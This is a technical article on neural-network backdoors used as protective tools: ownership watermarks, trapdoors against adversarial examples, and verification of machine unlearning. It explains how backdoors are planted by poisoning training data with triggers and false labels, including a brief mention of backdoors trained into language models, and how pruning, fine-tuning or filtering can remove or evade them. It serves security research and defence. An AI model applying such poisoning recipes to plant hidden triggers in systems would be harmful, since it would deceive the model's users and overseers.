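# Backdoors as benevolent tools: watermarking neural networks, trapping adversarial examples and verifying machine unlearning

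## What a backdoor is and how it can serve as a test

A backdoor is a response trained into a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the network behaves normally. Researchers first studied backdoors as attacks. For example, a supplier might sell a model that reads traffic signs correctly until a certain sticker appears on one. Since 2018 researchers have also used backdoors for protection. Whoever plants a backdoor knows something about the model that outsiders do not, and can check later whether the backdoor is still there. This lets an owner recognise stolen copies of a model, a defender catch people trying to fool it, and a user test whether a company has removed their data from it.

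### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, for example pictures of handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9. Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They start with a neural network, a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and a training set, in which each example has a label giving the correct answer. An input passes through layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and passes on a result, called its activation. The last layer gives a probability for every class, and the most probable class is the output. During training, the developers measure how far the outputs are from the labels (the loss), adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat this many times. They then measure accuracy on examples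 they held back.

This procedure does not check whether the labels are true. If some examples carry a small mark and a false label, a network that links the mark to the false label has a lower loss than one that does not, so training pushes the network to learn that link.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how well this works. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it does well on held-back examples. Their simplest experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small network that normally reaches 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random share of the training images, lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy (a spot that is dark in the originals), gave the copies a false label, and trained as usual. The false label is the target label, the output that the trigger is meant to produce. They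 tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases fell slightly, so the customer's accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor. The backdoor success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, was at least 99.91%.

The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and the network labelled about 90% of stop signs marked with it as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a normal network. Gu and his co-authors then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

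The extra rule has little effect on how a large network handles normal inputs because the network has spare capacity. In one of the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, measured the spare capacity more directly. In each of three backdoored networks, for faces, speech and traffic signs, they deleted neurons from one late layer, starting with those least active on normal inputs. They had to delete between 68% and 82% of that layer before the backdoor stopped working reliably. Accuracy on normal inputs was still close to the original by then, so most of the layer had contributed little to the network's intended task.

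A planter therefore has two aims, normal behaviour on normal data and the secret response on triggered data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, who train useful backdoors into large language models, combine them in one training objective:

minimise over θ: average of L(f(x), y) over normal data + λ × average of L(f(x′), t) over triggered data

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, f for the network with those numbers, and L for the loss. A normal input x has the correct output y, and a triggered input x′ has the planted output t. The weight λ sets how much the secret response counts relative to everything else. The BadNets recipe sets λ implicitly, since adding marked copies of one tenth of the training images amounts to λ = 0.1. Gu and his co-authors found that about this share was enough to plant a backdoor on MNIST. As they raised it, the network made fewer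 errors on triggered digits and more on ordinary ones.

### Adversarial examples

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, shows a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly next to an altered copy that looks identical to a human but gets the wrong label.

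Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started from a correctly classified image and used a computer to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every image on every network they studied. Random changes are far less effective. When they added so much random noise to digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. It got none of the adversarial versions right, even though the changes to those were more than ten times smaller.

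In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation for why changes too small to see can fool a neural network. A neuron forms a weighted sum of its n inputs, with weights of average size m. If someone shifts every input by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n. An MNIST digit has 784 input values and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, so with weights of the same average size, an equally faint change has 192 times the effect on the sum for the photograph.

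In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks in two ways. First, a backdoor's trigger works on almost any image, whereas an adversarial change is fitted to one particular image. This difference is not strict, since researchers have also found single adversarial changes that fool a network on many images. The second difference matters here: someone has to plant a backdoor by tampering with the model, but adversarial examples can be found in a model that was trained honestly. The two can still interact, because a search for adversarial examples looks for small changes that produce a wrong label, and a backdoor provides one.

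### Plant, wait, query, count

The protective uses of backdoors follow the same plan. Someone plants a secret response, either directly in a model or in data that will be used to train one. Another party may then copy, attack or retrain the model. Later, a tester examines how the model handles triggered inputs and counts how many results match the secret response.

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses a backdoor as an ownership watermark that is present in every copy of the model. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) plants backdoors, called trapdoors, as bait so that searches for adversarial examples lead to them. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) lets users hide private backdoors in their own data before handing it over.

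| Use | Who plants | Who tests | The opponent | What a match means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The model's owner | The owner, or a third party the owner wants to convince | Someone who has copied the model | The suspect model is probably a copy |
| Trapdoor | The defender who runs the model | The same defender, on every incoming input | Someone searching for adversarial examples | The input is probably an attack |
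| Private backdoor | A user, in their own data | The same user, after asking for deletion | A server that may have kept the data in the model | The model probably still reflects the data |

Trapdoors fit the plan loosely, because the opponent supplies the input and the defender compares activity inside the network with a stored pattern instead of counting labels. In all three cases, the opponent gains when the tester misses a match. A false alarm instead harms a competitor who trained their own model, an ordinary visitor, or a server that did delete the data.

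### How many matches are enough

Suppose an owner has a trigger set of 20 images, each with a target label drawn at random from ten classes, and sends the images to a suspect model. A model without the watermark has a one-in-ten chance of matching each label, whatever it answers, because the owner drew the labels at random. Such a model would therefore match two of the 20 labels on average.

If each of n triggers matches with probability q, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly j matches as C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. For n = 20 and q = 0.1, summing this from j = 10 to j = 20 gives about 0.00000715, so an unmarked model would match on ten or more triggers about 7 times in a million.

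The tester has to fix a threshold in advance and can then make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when an unmarked model reaches the threshold, and a false negative occurs when a marked model falls short of it. The false negative rate depends on how well the backdoor still works, and an opponent may have damaged it. The table gives both risks for 20 triggers.

| Matches required | False positive (unmarked model) | False negative, if the backdoor works 80% of the time | False negative, if it works 50% of the time |
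|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3% | below 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 0.002% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 0.06% | 41% |
| 15 | below 0.0001% | 20% | 98% |

A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more backdoored models. Using more triggers lowers both risks together. In their deletion test, Sommer and colleagues fix an acceptable false positive rate, one in a thousand in their main experiments, and then calculate how often a server that kept the data would escape detection.

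The figure of 7 in a million depends on the one-in-ten rate, which holds if the owner chose the labels at random before seeing the model's answers. An owner who picked them afterwards could score 20 out of 20 on any model. A private backdoor uses the same target label throughout, so the random-label argument does not cover it, and the user has to measure the rate. Sommer and his colleagues did so with triggers that were absent from the models' training data. The triggers produced the target label between 7.75% and 10.98% of the time on three ten-class image collections, and 26.49% of the time on news articles in four classes, close to the chance rates of 10% and 25%. If a trigger happens to resemble one of the real classes and the rate is 20%, ten or more matches out of 20 occur by luck about 26 times in ten thousand, over 300 times as often as at 10%.

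### Finding and removing backdoors

To stop attackers, researchers developed ways to find and remove backdoors. A thief can use the same methods to strip a watermark, and a server operator can use them to hide data they kept.

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor's trigger by finding, for each label, the smallest pattern that pushes inputs from all the other classes into that label. This pattern has to be large in a normal network, but it can be as small as the trigger if the label has a backdoor, so one unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. Wang and colleagues used this method to tell six backdoored networks from their clean counterparts. They then put the recovered pattern on some training images, kept the correct labels, and trained the networks a little further, which cut the backdoors' success rate from 97% or more to under 7%. On a traffic-sign network with 43 classes, the search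 failed when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, or when more than eight classes had their own backdoors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, add that it can also flag a strong natural feature, such as a deer's antlers, as a trigger.

Someone can remove a backdoor by pruning neurons without knowing its trigger. They run normal inputs through the network and delete neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy begins to fall. When Liu and colleagues accepted a loss of about four percentage points of accuracy, the backdoor's success rate dropped from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. They also built backdoors that share neurons with the normal task, and pruning those networks severely reduced their accuracy before it removed the backdoor.

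Fine-tuning, or further training the finished model on clean data, is the most ordinary of these methods and often the weakest. Neurons that are inactive on clean inputs are not corrected, so the backdoor can survive unchanged. In experiments by Liu and his co-authors, fine-tuning removed the face backdoor, but the speech backdoor still worked 44% of the time and the traffic-sign backdoor 92%. Wang and his co-authors found success rates above 93% after fine-tuning four networks with BadNets-style backdoors, though they made only one pass over the data, while Liu's team trained until the network stopped changing. Pruning before fine-tuning worked better, leaving success rates of 0%, 2% and 29% on Liu's three networks. Later backdoors have resisted this combination too. When the design in *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), which has a separate trigger for each target label, was tested against the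 pruning step, accuracy on normal inputs fell faster than backdoor success at every level of pruning, so a thief who pruned such a model would lose the accuracy that made it worth stealing.

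## Embedding an ownership watermark in a classifier

To watermark a classifier, its owner trains it on normal data and a trigger set, which consists of altered images with chosen labels. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, compared eleven published schemes and found that all follow the same steps. The owner turns some source images into triggers, gives each a target label, and trains the network on both sets. The owner then checks that the network still performs its normal task and returns the target labels for the triggers. The schemes differ mostly in their triggers and labels, which affect how much matching labels prove and how easily a thief can interfere with the test.

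### Choosing the triggers

Guo and Potkonjak (2019), in *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking*, distinguish between collecting a fixed set of special images and adding a pattern to ordinary ones. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) tried both approaches in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*. Four of these authors also describe the method in an IBM patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021). For example, a content trigger can be the word "TEST" written on photographs of cars, a noise trigger can be random noise added to those photographs, and an unrelated trigger can be an image from outside the network's task, such as a handwritten 1. The target label is "airplane" in all three cases.

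Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract images and drew a separate random label for each. One of them, for example, has the label "automobile".

| Trigger | Can a normal input set it off? | Can a thief spot the test? | What one leaked trigger gives away | Change in test accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content added to images | Only if it contains a similar mark | With more difficulty, as most of the image is normal | The pattern, and so all the other triggers | −0.74 to +0.12 |
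| Noise added to images | Yes, if the network responds to noise in general | Depends on how strong the noise is | The kind of noise | −0.13 to +0.65 |
| Unrelated images | Unlikely | Easily | The class they come from | −0.70 to +0.59 |
| Abstract images | Unlikely | Easily | Nothing about the others | −0.04 to +0.18 |

The last column comes from Lee and colleagues, who planted each type in networks for five image collections. Every marked network returned the target label on at least 99.9% of its triggers, and its accuracy stayed within 0.75 points of an unmarked network's. They trained only one network for each combination of type and collection, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance, and an owner has to choose between the types for other reasons.

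Ordinary inputs can activate a watermark's trigger by accident. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *StealthMark* that endoscopy and ultrasound images often contain black edges, coloured patches, noise or text. A network that has learned such a pattern as its trigger may misread an ordinary scan. A distinctive logo reduces this risk, but noise is harder to control. According to the patent by Gu and colleagues, a network may memorise the particular noise it saw in training or learn to respond to any noise with the same statistical distribution. In the second case, the network could classify a grainy photograph of a car as an airplane. Handwritten digits and abstract images carry little risk because users of an object classifier have no reason to send them.

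An unmarked network can also return the target label by chance, but this is less likely with content triggers. A car with a small word on it still looks like a car, so an unmarked network will probably label it as one. Guo and Potkonjak warn that a pattern that is too prominent may also trigger networks that were never trained on it. An abstract image has no correct label to draw an unmarked network away from the target label, but such a network usually doesn't strongly favor any label. In a ten-class example from the standards body MPAI, an unmarked network labels an unrelated image "frog" with 10% confidence, the same as an even split across the classes, while the marked network labels it "truck" with 97% confidence.

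A thief who runs a stolen model as a service sees the owner's test queries along with everyone else's. Owners choose triggers that differ from normal inputs, so the thief can look for unusual images and answer them at random. An abstract picture is easier to spot among photographs than a photograph with a logo, but Lee and colleagues found all eleven schemes, including the four in the table, vulnerable to such filtering.

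Abstract images are safer than a pattern when a trigger leaks, which matters because the owner shows triggers to the operator of the suspect model at every test and may have to show them to a judge as well. Someone who sees a few photographs with "TEST" on them can guess the rest of the trigger set, but Adi and colleagues drew their images independently, so seeing some of them reveals nothing about the others. A pattern is more convenient for routine checks, because the owner can add it to any number of new images and the network will still respond. Companies use this method. The chipmaker NXP, for example, offers developers a tool that combines training images with a secret drawing and labels them as a different class.

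### Why random labels help

A correct label would not prove ownership, since any good classifier labels a picture of a cat "cat". Adi and colleagues' formal definition therefore requires target labels that differ from the true ones. Abstract images meet this requirement with any label because they have no true class.

Drawing a new label for each image also protects against accidental matches. If every trigger has the label "airplane" and an honest competitor's network happens to classify the pattern as an airplane, it could match on the whole trigger set. With ten trigger images labeled at random in a ten-class task, the chance of a full match is 1 in 10 billion. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, gives the same figure for this kind of watermark.

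*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) applies this approach to classifiers that represent each input as a very long vector. The owner generates the artificial trigger inputs and their random labels from a secret key, and can recreate the whole trigger set from that key. The owner also has to publish a commitment before releasing the model, to show later that the labels existed before the release.

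### Training on both sets

Adi and colleagues tested their watermark on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, for 60 passes through the data.

Developers train a network on one batch of examples at a time, adjusting the network's numbers after each batch. Adi and colleagues used batches of 100 normal images and added two randomly chosen triggers to each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass takes 500 batches and includes 1,000 trigger appearances, about ten for each of the 100 triggers. Over 60 passes, each trigger appears roughly 600 times and each normal image 60 times. The triggers make up only about 2% of the training examples, but the repetition lets the network memorise 100 images that have nothing in common.

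Adi and colleagues also tried adding four or eight triggers to each batch, but two worked best. They suspected that the reason was batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch. During training, the network keeps a running estimate of both for later use on single images. With more triggers in a batch, these unusual images would have more influence on the estimate, and training would take longer to settle.

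The owner can embed the watermark while training a new network or by further training a finished one. Training from scratch requires paying for the whole training run, which may be most of a large model's cost. Marking a finished model is cheaper, and it is the only option for an owner who thinks of a watermark after training. The two methods performed about equally well in initial tests, but watermarks embedded from the start survived later fine-tuning at least as well as those added afterward.

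### Checking accuracy and matches

After training, Adi and colleagues measured accuracy on normal test images and the share of triggers that received their target labels.

| Network | CIFAR-10, test images | CIFAR-10, triggers | CIFAR-100, test images | CIFAR-100, triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 93.42% | 7% | 74.01% | 1% |
| Marked from scratch | 93.81% | 100% | 73.67% | 100% |
| Marked after training | 93.65% | 100% | 73.62% | 100% |

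The marked and unmarked networks differ in accuracy by at most 0.39 percentage points, or 39 of the 10,000 test images, and on CIFAR-10 the marked network did slightly better. Training the same network twice can produce a difference of this size, so the results show no clear loss of accuracy. The unmarked networks gave the assigned label to 7 and 1 of the 100 triggers, close to the 10 and 1 expected by chance. Adi and colleagues also tried ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes. Accuracy was 66.64% without the watermark and 66.51% with it, and the share of matching triggers rose from 0% to 100%.

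Two networks with similar accuracy can give different answers to the same inputs. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) sets a stricter condition: the marked and unmarked networks may disagree on only a small share of test inputs. Given their accuracies on CIFAR-10, the unmarked network and the one marked from scratch could disagree on as little as 0.39% of the images, or on 12.77% if they never made a mistake on the same image. A customer who has built a product around one version of a model may notice changed answers when the owner replaces it with a marked version.

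The owner also has to set a threshold for later tests. *DeepTracer* (2025) tested many marked and clean models and chose a match rate of 20%, which separated the two groups. The risk of a false match at a given rate depends on the number of triggers. With 100 triggers randomly labelled from ten classes, an unmarked model would reach 20 matches by chance in about one test out of 500, but with only ten triggers it would reach two matches in about one test out of four.

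### What limits the number of triggers

Adi and colleagues warn that accuracy eventually falls as the trigger set grows, because the network has finite capacity and must memorise each abstract image and its label separately. In their experiments, using 100 triggers did not visibly reduce accuracy.

A network's limited capacity for triggers matters most to an owner who expects several disputes. Once a trigger is public, a thief can retrain the model to answer it differently, so Adi and colleagues suggest planting several trigger sets and revealing a new one each time. The number of sets the network can hold then limits how often the owner can prove ownership this way. A pattern shared by all the trigger images needs less capacity because the network learns one rule for them all, but a single public test would reveal the pattern.

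### Designs that avoid wrong labels

A watermarked model is trained to misclassify certain inputs. When these are abstract images, the errors have almost no effect on users, since nobody relies on the answers. A pattern added to ordinary images is more dangerous, because anyone who discovers it can put it on a car and make the model classify the car as an airplane. The owner has then built the same weakness into the product that an attacker would have planted. Several recent designs try to remove or restrict the wrong answers, but most of them make the watermark harder to test.

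StealthMark, by Yu and colleagues, protects networks that outline organs or tumours in medical images by hiding the mark in the model's confidence. Such a network gives every pixel a probability of belonging to the organ, and a threshold turns these probabilities into an outline. When the trigger is present, the network slightly raises the lowest probabilities in the background or lowers the highest ones inside the organ. With a threshold of 50%, for example, a background pixel could go from 1% to 10% and still count as background, so the outline stays the same. A detector looks for this shift. The owner then runs LIME, which estimates which parts of an image influenced an output, and the resulting map shows a QR code that identifies the owner.

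On SAM, a widely used model for outlining objects, the watermark worked more than 95% of the time on each of several medical image collections, and two standard accuracy measures fell by less than 1%. The test needs the model's probabilities, so it fails if a service returns only the outline. Yu and colleagues consider this a minor problem in medicine, where clinicians often need the probabilities to adjust the threshold. But a thief could still defeat the test by returning only outlines.

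Classifiers that return probabilities pose a similar problem. *On the Weaknesses of Backdoor-based Model Watermarks* (2024) notes that services report different numbers of top classes and rounding or deliberate noise can corrupt the probabilities. Its watermark, TOPMark, replaces the chosen class with a binary target and uses a secret hash, a fixed scrambling rule, to decode it. The method works with different numbers of reported classes and averages out moderate noise, but it needs more than a single predicted label.

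*OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023) instead trains a network to label triggered images correctly until the owner applies a secret key, which is a set of numbers added to the weights of one layer. The network then returns the target labels. Without the key, triggered CIFAR-10 images received their target label between 8.95% and 10.48% of the time, about as often as in an unmarked network. With the key, the rate was at least 99.93% on all three image datasets tested. Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images stayed close to that of an unmarked network when the key was not applied. Applying the key to the first layer reduced accuracy from 80.85% to 67.63%, while applying it to the fourth layer reduced it only from 81.63% to 80.51%. To apply the key, however, the owner needs access to the suspect model's weights, which a thief who offers the model only as an online service will not provide.

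*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) places a signature checker beside the network. If a query carries a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce, the checker returns the watermark's wrong label. Otherwise the user gets the network's normal answer. Outsiders therefore cannot trigger the wrong labels even if they know the watermark exists. Fine-tuning does not weaken the watermark, because it is separate from the network's weights. However, a thief who uses model extraction trains a new network on the normal answers, and this copy has neither the checker nor the watermark.

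Deliberate errors could be especially dangerous in robots. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents GuardVLA, a watermark for models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The owner hides a secret message as a faint pattern in the images used for fine-tuning. To check for the mark, a tester switches the model from its benign mode to a trigger mode, and a detector estimates the probability that the mark is present. Two comparison models, one trained on clean images and the other on noise, are used to make sure that the mark corresponds only to the owner's pattern.

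A watermark can cause a model to give wrong answers even when all the training labels are correct. *X-Mark* (2026) protects a medical image collection against unauthorised use by making faint changes to some images while leaving their labels correct. A model trained on the collection learns to link these changes with a target class. To test a suspect model, the owner adds the changes to other images and checks whether the probability of the target class rises significantly. A successful test depends on the model misclassifying the marked images, so a patient's scan that happened to carry the mark could get the wrong result.

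An owner can also avoid the problem by planting no watermark. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) tests whether a suspect diffusion model, a type of image generator, has memorised some of the owner's private training data. The method flags the suspect only if it passes a statistical test on that data and also differs clearly from public reference models, each with a p-value cutoff of one in a million. In the paper's experiments, the evidence survived fine-tuning and small changes to the model's weights. The owner must keep the data private, however, because the method could otherwise flag a competitor who had trained on the same images without stealing the model.

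## Proving ownership to a third party

A judge should not accept a claim of ownership just because the suspect model returns every target label, even though this may convince the owner. The claimant could have picked the labels after seeing the model's answers, which would give a perfect score on any model.

In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of fraud on spiking neural networks, in which a neuron builds up charge and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. Their watermark is a string of bits, and the owner reads each one by checking whether a secretly chosen neuron is above its threshold at a particular moment. A model with a 64-bit watermark passes if at least 51 bits match. If each bit were a coin toss, a random key would pass about once in a million tries, and none of the 30,000 random keys they tested passed. But a dishonest claimant can inspect the model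 first and choose neurons and bits that already match, and a key made this way passed.

An owner must therefore show that the triggers and labels existed before anyone could have extracted them from the model. Adi and colleagues do this with cryptographic commitments.

### Sealing the triggers in advance

A commitment lets the owner fix a value now and keep it hidden until later. To commit to a value x, the owner draws a random string r and computes a code c = Com(x, r). This can be done, for example, with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short code that nobody knows how to reverse. The owner publishes c and keeps x and r secret. To open the commitment, the owner reveals x and r, and anyone can recompute the code and compare it with c.

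A commitment has to be hiding, which means that c reveals nothing about x. Without the random string r, an outsider could work out a label in a ten-class task by computing the code for each of the ten possible values and seeing which one matches c. The commitment also has to be binding, which means that the owner cannot find a different x and r that produce the same c. This stops a claimant from swapping triggers after seeing how a suspect model answers.

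A commitment is only useful if it has a reliable date. Adi and colleagues suggest publishing the commitments on a time-stamped bulletin board, such as a blockchain, before any verification. Riaño and colleagues require the owner to do this before releasing the model, because anyone who downloads it can start fitting keys to it. Their commitment also covers the owner's identity, the release and a hash of the exact model file.

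### KeyGen, Mark and Verify

The scheme by Adi and colleagues consists of three algorithms. KeyGen draws a set of triggers, T, assigns each a wrong label, and commits to each trigger and each label separately. The owner publishes these commitments as the verification key, vk. The owner keeps the marking key, mk, secret; it contains the triggers, the labels and the random strings that open the commitments.

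Mark takes a model and the marking key and trains the triggers into the model.

Verify takes both keys and a suspect model, and a judge runs it in three steps:

1. Check that every label differs from the true label of its trigger.
2. Check that the marking key opens all the published commitments.
3. Send the triggers to the suspect model and count the matches. The model must return the sealed label on all but a share e of the triggers.

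With 100 triggers and e = 0.1, the claim succeeds if the model matches on at least 90 of them. The judge needs only black-box access to the suspect model, but a person has to look at the triggers in the first step.

### What the scheme has to guarantee

Adi and colleagues require a marked model to be about as accurate as an unmarked one, and their marked models met this requirement in tests on CIFAR and ImageNet. They define the other three properties using games against an opponent who knows all the algorithms but has limited computing time.

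| Property | What the opponent has | How the opponent wins |
|---|---|---|
| No trivial ownership | Only the algorithms, and must fix both keys before the model exists | Verify accepts those keys for the new model |
| Unremovability | The marked model and the owner's verification key | By producing an equally accurate model on which the owner's keys fail |
| Unforgeability | The marked model and the owner's verification key, but not the marking key | By finding a marking key that Verify accepts together with the owner's verification key |

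The opponent's chance of winning each game must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows.

### How the proof works

Accuracy is the easiest property to prove because the backdoor adds errors only on the triggers, which are a tiny share of all possible inputs.

Unforgeability follows from the commitments' hiding and binding properties. To use the owner's published commitments, a thief has to open them without knowing what they contain. Because the commitments hide their contents, a thief who succeeded would almost certainly open at least one to a value other than the original, which binding makes infeasible.

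Binding also prevents trivial ownership, since it forces a false claimant to fix the triggers and labels before seeing the model. If a trigger has a true label, the sealed label must differ from it, but an accurate model will usually give the true label. If a trigger has no true label, Adi and colleagues assume that the model answers at random, so in a task with L classes its answer matches the sealed label with probability 1/L. Either way, the share of matching labels should fall well below the share required.

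The proof of unremovability first shows that the published commitments do not help a thief. If someone replaced them one by one with commitments to unrelated triggers, the thief could not tell the difference and would succeed about as often as before. The thief therefore has to remove the backdoor using the model alone.

The second step simply assumes that removing the backdoor is hard. Adi and colleagues call this assumption persistency. It holds that any method that can remove the backdoor in a given time while keeping the model accurate can also make any other model, however bad, accurate in the same time. Removing the watermark would then take as much work as training a new model, so a thief who could do it would have little reason to steal one.

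Persistency is the strongest assumption in the proof, and it does not hold for backdoors in general. Pruning removed some of the backdoors from early attacks with far less computation than a full training run, and reduced accuracy by a few percentage points. An owner who relies on the theorem needs separate evidence that their particular watermark resists removal.

### How many triggers an owner needs

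A false claimant's chance of succeeding by luck depends on the number of triggers. An unmarked model matches each randomly labelled trigger with probability 1/L, but Verify accepts a claim only if the model matches at least a share 1 − e of the triggers. The share matched must therefore exceed the expected share by at least 1 − e − 1/L.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such luck. For |T| independent yes-or-no results, the chance that the share of yeses exceeds its expected value by d or more is at most exp(−2|T|d²). Setting d = 1 − e − 1/L and requiring the chance to be at most 2^−n gives

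exp(−2|T|(1 − e − 1/L)²) ≤ 2^−n

and, after taking logarithms,

|T| ≥ n ln 2 / (2(1 − e − 1/L)²).

For ten classes, e = 0.1 and n = 40, the numerator is 27.7 and the denominator is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28, so the owner needs 22 triggers. The chance that a false claim succeeds by luck is then below one in a trillion. Both the preprint and the conference version of the paper by Adi and colleagues give a different bound, n ln 2 / (1/L + e − 1). That bound has a negative denominator for ordinary values and would give about −35 triggers here.

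Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of triggers needed. The exact binomial formula shows that 15 triggers, with one mismatch allowed, meet the same limit. Tolerating more mismatches requires many more triggers. An owner who accepts a match rate of 50% in order to recognise damaged copies needs 87 by the Hoeffding bound. A two-class task with e = 0.1 also needs 87, because an unmarked model gets half the labels right by chance. Going from ten classes to a hundred reduces the number needed by only four.

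The limit has to be very low because a false claimant can try more than once. Someone who publishes commitments to a million different trigger sets, and later opens whichever fits best, multiplies their chance of success by up to a million. With n = 40, that chance is still about one in a million.

### Proving ownership more than once

The judge needs the marking key, which contains the triggers, to run Verify. Anyone else who sees the key can retrain the model to answer the triggers differently, so that they no longer prove ownership. Adi and colleagues do not consider this a problem if a trusted judge keeps the key secret. But Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, point out that a lawsuit may require the owner to show the evidence to several parties.

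One remedy is to reveal a new set of triggers at each hearing. If each hearing uses 22, the 100 triggers that Adi and colleagues planted would be enough for four hearings.

The other remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner would prove that they know triggers and labels that open the published commitments and match the suspect model's answers. The first step of Verify is the difficult part, because nobody can check that a label is wrong without seeing the image.

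Adi and colleagues solve this by revealing some of the triggers. The owner seals 4n triggers in commitments, then opens each with probability one half, so that anyone can check that the opened triggers are wrongly labelled. If the owner cheated by including k correctly labelled triggers, the chance that none of them is opened is 2^−k, or about one in a million for k = 20. So if the check succeeds, most of the unopened triggers are almost certainly wrongly labelled too. A hash of the commitments determines the selection, so the owner cannot simply pick which triggers to open.

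The owner trains only the unopened triggers into the model and uses them for the zero-knowledge proof. The proof does not reveal these triggers, so the owner can repeat it any number of times. Adi and colleagues described this procedure in 2018 but left an efficient implementation to others.

Sheybani and colleagues built a working system for a different watermark, which the owner reads from activations inside the network. The owner computes a single proof, which any number of people can check. In the quickest image-recognition example, computing the proof took 11 seconds and checking it took a millisecond. The proof for their largest example was 128 bytes.

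The system has limits that matter in a dispute. The verifier needs the suspect model itself, so the system does not work if a thief offers the model only as an online service. A trusted party must generate the cryptographic keys for the proof. Sheybani and colleagues also assume that the owner follows the protocol, which a dishonest claimant might not do. Their proof shows that a secret key produces the watermark, but not when the owner chose the key, so the owner still needs a dated commitment.

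### When a thief adds a second watermark

A thief can plant another trigger set in the stolen model and claim to be the owner. Both parties then pass the matching test. Adi and colleagues tried this on a network that they had watermarked while training it from scratch. They added 100 new triggers, training on them for as many passes as they had used for the original ones. After further fine-tuning, the network still returned the assigned labels for the original triggers, but matches on the new triggers dropped sharply.

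A judge could in principle fine-tune a disputed model and see which watermark fades. But in this experiment, the owner's watermark had been there since the start of training. If the owner had added it to a finished model, as the thief has to do, the difference in fading might be much smaller.

A simpler way to settle ownership is to compare dates. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that a thief needs the model to add a watermark to it. If the owner published a commitment before releasing the model, the thief's commitment will always have a later date.

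*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an ownership test for language models that does not depend on dates. Each party has to produce an unmarked original and a copy that contains only their own watermark. The thief never had the unmarked original. If the thief fakes one by subtracting their own watermark from the stolen model, the result still contains the owner's watermark. The test would not help an owner who watermarked a model while training it from scratch, because no unmarked version ever existed.

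Some schemes also tie the triggers to a person, so that a thief who discovers the triggers cannot claim them. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the owner's digital signature determines the watermark pattern. A trusted authority checks that the signature belongs to the owner, then tests the model for the pattern. *EmbTracker* (2026) hashes a signature to choose trigger words from a language model's vocabulary. Liu and colleagues note that an owner can create the same link by including their name in the dated commitment.

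### Accusers who never owned the model

A dated commitment to a trigger set does not protect against an accuser who prepares triggers that will work on other people's future models. Liu and colleagues showed that this is possible because adversarial examples often transfer, so an image that fools one network tends to fool others with the same task. An accuser can commit to a trigger set made of such images and their wrong labels. If a competitor later trains a model independently, the model is likely to make the same mistakes, and the accuser's commitment will have a genuine earlier date.

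The proof by Adi and colleagues does not rule this out. It assumes that a model is usually right on triggers that have a true label, but accuracy measures performance on typical inputs. A network that labels most ordinary photographs correctly can still be wrong on nearly all images altered to mislead it.

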